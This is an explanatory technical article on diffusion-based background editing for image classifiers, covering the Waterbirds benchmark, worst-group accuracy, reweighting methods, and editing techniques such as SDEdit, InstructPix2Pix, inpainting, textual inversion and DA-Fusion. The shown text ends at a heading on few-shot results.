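# Diffusion-based editing of image backgrounds to break spurious correlations

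## Why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, and how Waterbirds measures it

Diffusion-based background editing alters the photographs used to train or test image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description by removing noise step by step. It can also edit an existing photograph, for example by replacing the lake behind a bird with a forest. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to vary the surroundings, weather or lighting in training and test images. The usual aim is a classifier that recognizes an object without depending on its typical surroundings.

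Some methods with the same aim need less computation, such as pasting the object onto another photograph, distorting the training images in simple ways, or changing how much each image counts in training. It is unclear how much a diffusion model adds to these. Much of the evidence comes from one artificial benchmark, a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds, so its details matter more than usual.

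### Spurious correlations and the average error

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), in which most cows in the training set stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these images fails on cows on a sandy beach, because it could reduce its training error by associating green with cows and beige with camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already shown this failure in real recognition software, which handled cows on alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified cows on a beach.

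Grass is a spurious feature here. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data even though the feature does not define the class. ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which most vision networks first train, contains many. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention that most of its pictures of tench, a fish, show an angler holding the fish. More worryingly, they also cite networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-ray images.

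Ordinary training rewards such shortcuts because of what it optimizes. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. We can split this sum into groups of images that share a class and a spurious feature, such as cows on grass or cows on sand. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images with average loss $L_g$, ERM minimizes $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,L_g$. Cows on sand have a tiny $n_g/n$, so a network can do very badly on them while barely raising the overall average loss.

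This alone doesn't explain why the network picks the background, because a rule based on the animal's shape would also be right about the cow on the beach and so have an even lower average loss. Backgrounds are also easy to learn. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, note that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often take up most of the picture, and that neural networks are biased towards simple features even when these are irrelevant to the class.

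Relying on the background can help a classifier while the background is correlated with the class, but it causes errors when that correlation breaks. When Kirichenko and colleagues reduced background reliance in a network for nine broad ImageNet classes, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, because the background helps to predict the class in those photographs.

### The construction of Waterbirds

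Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds so that they could set the strength of the correlation between bird type and background. The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of bird photographs with a species label and a pixel-level outline for each bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, mallards and grebes, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues used the outlines to cut out each bird and paste it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scene images. Water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

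The Waterbirds training set places 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because otherwise the rare combinations would have too few images for a reliable measurement. The paper that introduced Waterbirds notes that this even split was possible only because the images are generated, and that in practice a validation set would usually be as skewed as the training data.

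The table gives the resulting counts, along with those for a smaller version from the 2023 work on ALIA, a diffusion method. That version has no mismatched birds in training or validation.

| Group | Standard training | Standard validation | ALIA training | ALIA validation | Test (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 874 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 0 | 0 | 2,255 |
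| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 265 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 1,139 | 600 | 5,794 |

Some papers report these numbers incorrectly. The supplement to *DDB*, a 2025 diffusion method, lists 1,018 waterbirds on water, but the count must be 1,057 for the groups to add up to 4,795. Kirichenko and colleagues give the right four numbers but assign each to the wrong group.

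Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which break the correlation between bird and background. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for any water scene and "landbird" for any forest correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the standard training set (95.0%), but gets every image in both minority groups wrong. On the test set, where backgrounds are balanced, it correctly labels 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images (50%).

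The Waterbirds test images are cut-and-paste composites. Background swapping, which cuts out birds and pastes them onto other scenes, makes training images of the same kind, while a diffusion model makes somewhat different ones. Waterbirds therefore probably makes background swapping look more effective than it is.

### Average, class-balanced and worst-group accuracy

Roder and Schweighofer use "average accuracy" as it should be used, to mean the share of test images that the classifier gets right. Sagawa and colleagues instead compute the accuracy in each of the four groups and average the four figures, weighting each by its group's share of the *training* set. The result estimates accuracy on new data as skewed as the training data. By this measure, the background-only rule scores 95.0% on the balanced test set, although it gets half of the images wrong.

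Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on landbirds and the accuracy on waterbirds, which corrects for landbirds making up 4,510 of the 5,794 test images. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of the four group accuracies, $\min_g \text{Acc}_g$.

Three made-up classifiers show how far these can diverge on the same test set:

| Classifier | Training-weighted average | Share of test images correct | Class-balanced accuracy | WGA |
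|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Correct on everything except 385 of the 642 waterbirds on land | 99.3% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 40.0% |

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%. A classifier that got all of them wrong would therefore lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy when each group is weighted by its share of the training set.

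Real networks behave like this. Sagawa and colleagues used plain ERM to train a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% WGA. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but WGA was 6.7%, close to what the background-only rule scores. The fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 240 in the minority groups, so the way it fit those images did not carry over to new images from the same groups.

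Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the figure to look at, but it is noisy. It can depend on as few as 642 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points at 90% accuracy. The ERM baseline also varies widely. On the standard split, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 62.6%, while Kirichenko and colleagues list it at 74.9%. Some of a claimed ten-point gain over ERM may therefore come from the choice of baseline.

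### Reweighting: GroupDRO and DFR

The simplest remedy is to reweight the training images without editing them. With weights inversely proportional to group size, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. A classifier that relies only on the background then has a high training loss, because it misclassifies the images with large weights.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues developed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, adjusts the weights as training goes along. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

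$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

In practice the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to 1. At each step it:

- takes a training example and computes its loss;
- multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights;
- updates the network with a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight.

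Groups on which the network does badly thus gain influence until it does better on them.

A large network can fit all 4,795 training images perfectly, which leaves every group with a loss near zero and GroupDRO with no worst group to emphasize. In the original paper, GroupDRO with standard settings reached only 76.9% WGA on Waterbirds. It needed a far stronger penalty on large weights, or very early stopping, to reach about 85%. Also adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, on the grounds that a network overfits small groups more, raised it to 90.5%.

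GroupDRO needs the background label of every training image. Waterbirds includes these labels, but somebody has to add them to ordinary photographs. GroupDRO also uses group labels on the validation set to choose settings such as the penalty strength.

Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs much less. It builds on the observation that a network trained with ERM has usually learned what the birds look like but gives the background too much weight in its final decision. To show this, they trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths and tested each on both the usual composites and the same birds against plain grey.

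| Training correlation | WGA on composites | WGA on grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% (standard) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% (no minority images) | 38.4% | 94% |

The network's score for a composite image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When those two scores favor different classes, a strong background score can outweigh a correct bird score.

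DFR keeps the whole network except its last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. It replaces that layer with a logistic regression fitted on a small group-balanced set, using a penalty that drives the coefficients of useless features to zero. For Waterbirds, that set comes from the validation images, where the smallest of the four groups has 133 images, so a balanced sample has 532. DFR repeats the fit on ten different balanced samples and averages the results. It needs group labels only for the validation images, not for the training set.

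It is less certain how general this observation is. These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without this pretraining, but they could not recover the true feature well when it was a photograph, the spurious feature was a much simpler handwritten digit, and the two were perfectly correlated. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

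According to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods in this literature tune their settings on group-labelled validation data, including those that use no group labels in training. Roder and Schweighofer instead select models by ordinary validation accuracy, which makes their results harder to compare with those of other methods but closer to what a practitioner could achieve.

### The fully correlated split

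All of this assumes that some minority images exist. In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, the paper that introduced ALIA, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) removed them from the training and validation sets. Their training set has only 874 landbirds on land and 265 waterbirds on water, a quarter of each majority group in the standard split. They set aside 650 landbirds on water and 189 waterbirds on land to measure how much real minority images would have helped.

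On this split, a rule that uses only the background and a rule that uses only the bird both classify all 1,139 training images correctly. Reweighting the images cannot favour one rule over the other, because both have zero weighted error under any non-negative weights. The two missing groups have no images to upweight. Reweighting can only balance the 874 landbirds against the 265 waterbirds, which corrects the class proportions but leaves the correlation between bird type and background unchanged.

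Without minority images in training, GroupDRO takes its maximum over only two groups, each a whole class, and DFR has no group-balanced set to fit on unless minority images come from somewhere else. In the table above, the network trained without minority images still recognized birds on grey with 94% accuracy, so it had learned bird features, but the training data gave it no reason to rely on them over the background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority images, both GroupDRO and DFR had a lower WGA than plain ERM. Model selection also fails, because a rule that uses only the background gets a perfect score on a validation set without minority images. Jo and colleagues' 2026 reweighting method needs group labels only on validation images, but they still list missing validation groups as an open problem.

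"Fully correlated" refers to several different datasets, so scores on one cannot be compared directly with scores on another. Kirichenko and colleagues used a version with a 100% correlation that predates ALIA's. Roder and Schweighofer keep all 4,555 majority images, four times as many as Dunlap and colleagues.

When the labelled data contains no minority images, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. A person can mark where the bird is, or a model trained on many other pictures can supply images of birds against the wrong background.

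### What plain augmentation does to the background

Plain augmentation, which alters images without a generative model, also creates new training images. It needs no group labels and almost no extra compute, so it is the natural method to try first. Besides flips, crops and colour changes, three methods are often used as baselines.

CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one training image and pastes it over another, then mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a patch from a picture of a waterbird on a lake covers 30% of a picture of a landbird in a forest, the label becomes 30% waterbird and 70% landbird. The goal is to make the network use many local details instead of one distinctive part.

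Mixup blends two whole images pixel by pixel, for example at 70% and 30% strength, and blends their labels in the same ratio. The network learns to give intermediate answers for blended images, which tends to smooth its predictions.

RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed list (rotation, shearing, contrast, colour shifts and the like) and applies them all at the same strength. Only two numbers need tuning, the number of operations and their strength.

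None of these operations uses the boundary between bird and background. RandAugment rotates the gull and the sea together. Mixup adds a faint lake along with a faint waterbird, so the amount of lake in the blend still predicts the amount of "waterbird" in the label. CutMix could even do harm, because its rectangle may contain only water while the label still becomes 30% "waterbird".

LISA, a variant of Mixup, does target the spurious correlation. Jo and colleagues describe it as blending images that share a label but differ in the spurious feature, or share the spurious feature but differ in label. To choose these pairs, LISA needs group labels on the training set and some minority images, which GroupDRO also needs.

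Roder and Schweighofer trained with ERM and compared a heavy mixture of Mixup, CutMix and random colour changes with ordinary flips and crops. On the standard split, the heavy mixture left WGA about the same (74.3% against 74.9%) but lowered test accuracy from 93.6% to 87.4%. Without minority images, it lowered WGA from 33.4% to 15.9%. Validation accuracy was similar for both, so the heavily augmented network had not simply failed to learn. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the augmentations strengthen the network's reliance on the background, as one would expect when water with no bird in it counts towards the label. But they tested the methods only in combination and leave the cause open.

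## How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Flipping, cropping or recoloring a photograph of a gull cannot put the gull in a forest. A text-to-image diffusion model can draw a gull in a forest because it has learned what both look like from a vast collection of captioned pictures. But it generates pictures from scratch, while a useful training image has to keep the original bird, or at least the same kind of bird. Editing techniques differ mainly in how they preserve the bird.

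### Adding noise and removing it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later models build on. It adds a little random noise to a picture at each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing but noise remains. The amount added at step $t$ is $\beta_t$, and the full list of amounts is the noise schedule. The steps combine into one formula, which gives the noisy picture at any step directly:

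$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size. The original has weight $\sqrt{a_t}$ at step $t$, where the cumulative product $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and the step number and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$, by minimizing the squared error of its prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and repeats this update down to step 1:

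$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Each update subtracts a little of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh random noise, $\sigma_t z$. A variant called DDIM can leave out the fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture.

Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the work since 2022, applies this process to a compressed encoding of the picture instead of its pixels. A 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels. A decoder then turns the finished grid back into pixels.

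### Text guidance

The network also takes in the prompt, which a text encoder has turned into vectors. To make the output follow the prompt closely, most models use a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so one network learns to predict the noise with and without it. During generation they run the network both ways at every step and extrapolate from one prediction past the other:

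$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the model uses its ordinary prediction, and above 1 the prompt's effect is exaggerated. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the formula with $w = s-1$, which makes this default 6.5 in their notation. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the models that adopted the method.

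Ho and Salimans found that raising the guidance scale makes samples look better but more alike, because guidance favors pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess. When the prompt asks for a forest background, the forests become easier to recognize but less varied. If the prompt names only the gull, strong guidance may well also bring back the sea, because most photographs of gulls show the coast.

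### SDEdit: starting from a partly noised photograph

The simplest way to edit a real photograph skips the early part of generation. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, proposed it for turning rough colored strokes into realistic pictures, and image-to-image tools for Stable Diffusion add a text prompt. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pick an edit strength $t_0$ between 0 and 1.
2. Noise the photograph to step $1000\,t_0$ with the formula for $x_t$.
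3. Denoise from there, guided by a prompt that describes the picture wanted.

SDEdit can change every part of the image. The original affects the result only through what remains of it after noise is added, and the noise schedule determines how much remains. Stable Diffusion's usual schedule increases $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ linearly, taking $\beta_t$ from 0.00085 to 0.012. The first three columns below follow from this schedule.

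| Edit strength | Weight of original | Weight of noise | Signal-to-noise, one cell | Signal-to-noise, small bird (64 cells) | Signal-to-noise, background (4,032 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 1.4 | 12 | 91 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 39 |
| 3/4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

The last three columns give rough estimates for a bird 64 pixels wide in a 512-pixel photograph. Such a bird covers 8 × 8 of the 4,096 cells. Suppose a feature shifts every cell in a region by one unit. In a single cell, the signal-to-noise ratio is the weight of the original divided by the weight of the noise. Averaging over $n$ cells keeps the signal and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio rises by a factor of 8 for a feature that spans the bird and by about 63 for one that spans the background.

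The noise therefore wipes out the bird before the lake, the opposite of what background editing needs. At strength 3/4, the overall look of the scene is still far stronger than the noise, but the bird's general color is only about twice as strong, and a detail that fits in one cell, such as the shape of the bill, is gone. A real network does more than averaging, so the exact figures don't matter much, but the order of loss should hold. When there is enough noise to let the model replace the lake with a forest, it draws the bird mostly from the prompt. The prompt "a gull in a forest" will probably still produce some gull, but "a bird in a forest" will probably produce a forest bird.

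Meng and colleagues describe the same trade-off for whole images, where more noise makes the output more realistic but less faithful to the input. They found that strengths of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. They also proved an upper limit on the squared distance between input and output, which grows with the noise. Because this distance is summed over the whole image, a small bird can change completely and still account for only a small part of the limit.

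For large collections, they suggest tuning the strength on one randomly chosen image and reusing it for the rest. This is riskier when the object's size varies, because the same strength rewrites small birds more than large ones. Strengths also do not transfer between models. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, in which $\beta_t$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, the original's weight at strength 1/2 is 0.28 instead of 0.53.

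### InstructPix2Pix: learning to edit from examples

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained a model to carry out written instructions such as "change the background to a city". No large collection of before-and-after photographs with instructions existed, so they generated one:

- They wrote instructions and edited captions for 700 image captions, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them.
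- GPT-3 then produced 454,445 sets, each with a caption, an instruction and the caption after the edit.
- Stable Diffusion drew 100 candidate image pairs for each pair of captions, using prompt-to-prompt (described below) to keep the two images alike.
- A filter kept the pairs in which the change between the images best matched the change between the captions. It measured this with CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a common space.

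InstructPix2Pix fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on generated before-and-after image pairs with edit instructions, using the original image as an extra input. An edit takes seconds and needs no mask or per-image optimization.

The model has two guidance scales, one for the input image $c_I$ and one for the instruction $c_T$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\big(\epsilon_\theta(c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big) + s_T\big(\epsilon_\theta(c_I,c_T)-\epsilon_\theta(c_I,\varnothing)\big)$$

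Raising $s_I$ keeps the output closer to the original, and raising $s_T$ makes the edit stronger. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, but they adjusted both for each image, which is hard to do for thousands of training images.

This method doesn't guarantee that the bird stays unchanged, because the model has only learned to leave alone what the instruction does not mention. It does this better than SDEdit. When their edits matched the text change equally well, its outputs were notably more similar to the input images, as measured by CLIP. But that score covers the whole image, so it can't show whether an edit changed the background and preserved the bird, as a good background edit should.

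Brooks and colleagues also show failures that matter for training data. The model sometimes changes the image far too much, or fails to isolate the object named in the instruction. It also inherits correlations from the models behind it. For example, when instructed to make people look like doctors or flight attendants, it produces edits that reflect links between profession and gender. An editor with similar links between species and habitat would produce images that are less useful for breaking those links.

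### Prompt-to-prompt and null-text inversion

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, found a way to keep the layout of a generated picture while changing its prompt. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers, which compute a weight for every position in the picture and every word:

$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

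$Q$ comes from the picture's features, $K$ from the words, and $d$ is the length of their vectors. The weights for the word "bear" form a map that is strong where the bear stands. Hertz and colleagues use these maps as follows:

1. Generate the source picture from its prompt and keep the maps from every step.
2. Generate a second picture from the same starting noise, with the edited prompt.
3. During the early steps, which fix the composition, replace the new maps with the stored ones. After a chosen step $\tau$, let the new prompt's own maps take over.

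Using the same starting noise is not enough by itself. Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in the prompt without copying the maps produced a cake with a completely different shape.

The version useful for backgrounds copies the cross-attention maps of a single word. Hertz and colleagues kept only the maps for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt, and the butterfly kept its structure and appearance in new surroundings. This may not preserve a small bird's species. The maps in their model have at most 32 × 32 cells, and many have 16 × 16, where a bird an eighth of the picture's width covers 2 × 2 cells. That is enough to show where the bird is, but not the shape of its bill. Copying the maps for too many steps prevents requested changes of shape. In Hertz and colleagues' example, a bicycle that should have become a car stayed a bicycle.

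The method needs a picture that the model generated itself. For a real photograph, one first has to find starting noise that reproduces it, which is called inversion. DDIM has no random part, so running its steps backwards gives a rough answer, with a small error at each step. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, observed that strong text guidance magnifies these errors until the reconstruction no longer matches the photograph. Weak guidance reconstructs better but leaves too little power to edit. Their solution adjusts the empty prompt instead of the real one:

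1. Write a caption for the photograph, or let a captioning model do it.
2. Run DDIM backwards with a guidance scale of 1, and keep the whole sequence of noisy encodings $z^*_0, \dots, z^*_T$.
3. Generate forwards with the normal scale of 7.5. At each step, tune the vectors $\varnothing_t$ that stand for the empty prompt until the result lands close to the stored encoding:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\;\big\lVert z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, c)\big\rVert^2$$

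4. Keep the tuned vectors, edit the caption and apply prompt-to-prompt.

Here $\bar z_t$ is the encoding that the previous step reached. The model's weights and the caption's vectors stay fixed, so one inversion can be reused for many edits of the same photograph. The inversion also helps other editing methods. In their supplement, Mokady and colleagues show that it improves SDEdit, measuring closeness to the original image and match to the text.

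The main drawback is time. In their timing plot, 250 tuning iterations take about a minute per image, so the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would take roughly 84 hours one at a time. Tuning is more practical for a small test set, which is how the testing method LANCE uses it. *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025) describes a replacement that is more than 30 times faster with visually equivalent reconstruction. Tuning remains in use, and *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts it to adjust artistic style.

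### Inpainting: repainting only the background

Inpainting takes a mask $m$ that equals 1 where the model should repaint and 0 where it should not. To change the background, the mask covers everything except the bird. Only the masked region receives noise:

$$x_t = m \odot \left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon\right) + (1-m)\odot x_0$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Models built for inpainting learn to fill the noisy part from the prompt and the clean part. An ordinary diffusion model has only seen evenly noised pictures in training, so it needs a workaround. After every denoising step, the program overwrites the region outside the mask with the original, noised to the current level:

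$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow m \odot x_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot\left(\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon\right)$$

At the last step $a_0 = 1$, so the bird comes back without noise. Meng and colleagues also mention a masked version of SDEdit.

Of the five techniques, only this one is designed to keep the bird unchanged, though it can still alter the bird slightly. A model that works on encodings passes the whole picture through its decoder, which slightly changes fine detail, and an 8 × 8 cell on the bird's outline can contain both bird and water. Pasting the original pixels back over the bird corrects most of these changes.

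Hertz and colleagues object to masks because drawing them is laborious and because inpainting ignores what was under the mask. For background editing the second complaint loses much of its force, since the old background is what one wants to throw away. The mask itself is the bigger worry, and it can be wrong in two directions:

- If it treats part of the bird as background, the model paints forest over that part. Legs and bills are thin and easy to miss, and they help to tell a wader or duck from a songbird.
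- If it treats some background as bird, a rim of water stays around every waterbird. A classifier could learn the rim instead of the bird.

Even when the outline is perfect, the edited photograph contains clues that the background was replaced. A swimming duck moved to a forest floor looks odd because it has no visible legs, and its feathers are still lit as they were on the lake. The model may also extend the bird's body past the outline or add a second bird. Editing models that work on the whole image can adjust it for the new scene. Brooks and colleagues show a lake photograph in which the model adds wind ripples along with boats, and a reflection along with a skyline.

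### Textual inversion: words the model lacks

All these prompts assume that the model can draw what they name. It may never have learned a rare species, or may know it only from a different angle. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, add a new word to the model's vocabulary from three to five pictures. They put a placeholder word into neutral sentences such as "A photo of $S_*$" and search for the vector $v$ that makes the model best at removing noise from those pictures:

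$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v)) \big\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the encoded sentence with $v$ in the placeholder's position. The search starts from the vector for a rough description, such as "cat", and runs for 5,000 steps. All the model's weights stay frozen, so the model keeps its other knowledge, and the new word works in sentences like "a photograph of $S_*$ on the beach".

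One vector can hold details that people leave out of a written description. Gal and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe objects in up to 12 or up to 30 words. The descriptions covered the most prominent features but had too little detail for the model to reproduce finer ones, such as color patterns. Using a vector is therefore promising for birds, because identifying a species can depend on such patterns.

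Textual inversion preserves a concept but does not edit a particular picture, so the objects it generates may differ from the source object. DA-Fusion, introduced in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2023), therefore combines learned words with SDEdit.

Gal and colleagues learn a word for a concept from pictures that show it in varied settings. If every picture of a species instead shows the bird on water, as in the fully correlated Waterbirds split, nothing in the objective separates the bird from the water, and the learned word may well represent both.

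### Changing the background without changing the species

An edited image normally keeps the label of its source. If a photograph shows a gull on a lake, a weak edit leaves the lake in place and adds one more waterbird on water to the training set, which does no harm but doesn't help break the correlation. An edit strong enough to replace the lake can also replace the gull, leaving the image with the wrong label.

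These errors are unlikely to be random. A model redrawing a bird in a bamboo forest will tend to draw birds that live in forests, so the mistakes recreate the correlation that the edit should break. In the fully correlated split used for ALIA, 265 training images show waterbirds, all on water. Suppose the model edits each one into a forest scene and turns one in five of the birds into a landbird. The classifier would then train on 53 landbirds on land labelled "waterbird", and only the other 212 images would show waterbirds on land.

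A mask removes this risk only to the extent that it is accurate. Accurate masks are easy to get for Waterbirds because CUB supplies an outline of every bird. Other photographs need automatic detection and segmentation, which are least reliable when the object is small, partly hidden or similar in color to its surroundings.

Recent work mostly accepts that trade-off and uses better models. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) segment the object automatically and repaint the rest with FLUX.1 Fill, an inpainting model from Black Forest Labs. The same company's FLUX.1 Kontext (2025) follows written instructions without a mask, as InstructPix2Pix does. The FLUX.1 models mix image and noise differently from Stable Diffusion, so the table of edit strengths doesn't apply to them.

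Object preservation has been measured for older tools, in comparisons of InstructPix2Pix with SDEdit and of SDEdit with and without null-text inversion. These results don't show whether the newer models preserve objects better. Yadav and colleagues say the object's identity is preserved, but don't measure this in the main text of their paper. A direct test would compare the bird region alone before and after the edit, or run a species classifier on both. Yadav and colleagues do name the quality of the generated variants as a limitation, and propose filtering out poor ones in future work.

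## DA-Fusion: varying a few training images with learned class words

DA-Fusion is about the simplest way to apply textual inversion and SDEdit to a whole training set. Trabucco and colleagues designed it in 2023 for classifiers with only a few labelled images per class, not for breaking spurious correlations. It matters here because later methods reuse its parts and it shows what a diffusion model adds without being told to change the background.

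### The procedure

1. For each class, add a new word to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tune its vector on the class's few photographs for 1,000 steps. Every vector starts as the one for "the", so it gives no hint of the class.
2. Take a real photograph and draw an edit strength at random from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Add that much noise, then denoise with the prompt "a photo of a ClassX", where ClassX stands for the learned word. The result keeps the photograph's label.
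3. Repeat until every photograph has ten edited versions.
4. To fill each place in a training batch, pick a real photograph at random. Use it unchanged with probability 0.5, and otherwise use one of its ten edits.

A batch of 32 therefore holds about 16 real images and about four edits at each strength. The share of real images stays at about half however many edits exist, which limits how much the classifier can learn from artifacts in the generated images.

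Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) noted in *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* that even edits at full strength (1.0) resemble the source photograph when the model uses only 25 denoising steps. This fits the estimates above for Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, in which the overall look of the background survives at every strength.

### Training-data leakage

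Suppose we train a classifier on four photographs of trains and on Stable Diffusion's edits of them. Stable Diffusion learned from images across the internet, probably including a great many trains, and its edits may pass on some of what it learned. The classifier then benefits indirectly from extra real photographs, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that editing is a good form of augmentation. Trabucco and colleagues call this leakage. It may not matter to someone who just wants a train classifier, but the gain would shrink for objects the diffusion model has never been trained on, and a test on common objects can't show this.

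They tried two defences. The stronger one erases each class from the model's weights, using an existing technique that fine-tunes the denoising network until its prediction for the class name $c$ matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\eta$ is a positive number. This is the text guidance formula with a negative scale, so a prompt that names the class now steers the picture away from that class. Erasing one class took two hours on one GPU, or 160 hours for 80 classes.

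The easier defence only keeps the class name out of the prompt. It is much weaker, because the model can still generate trains and textual inversion may well find a vector that makes it do so. Erasure probably isn't complete either. It changes how the network responds to the class name, and a learned vector might still trigger whatever knowledge of the class remains.

Trabucco and colleagues also collected a dataset of drone photographs from western Montana, in which the task is to detect leafy spurge, an invasive weed. This dataset needs less protection against overlap with Stable Diffusion's training data. When they searched that data for matching images, the species first appeared in the 35th result, a close-up, and they found no pictures of it from above.

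### Few-shot results

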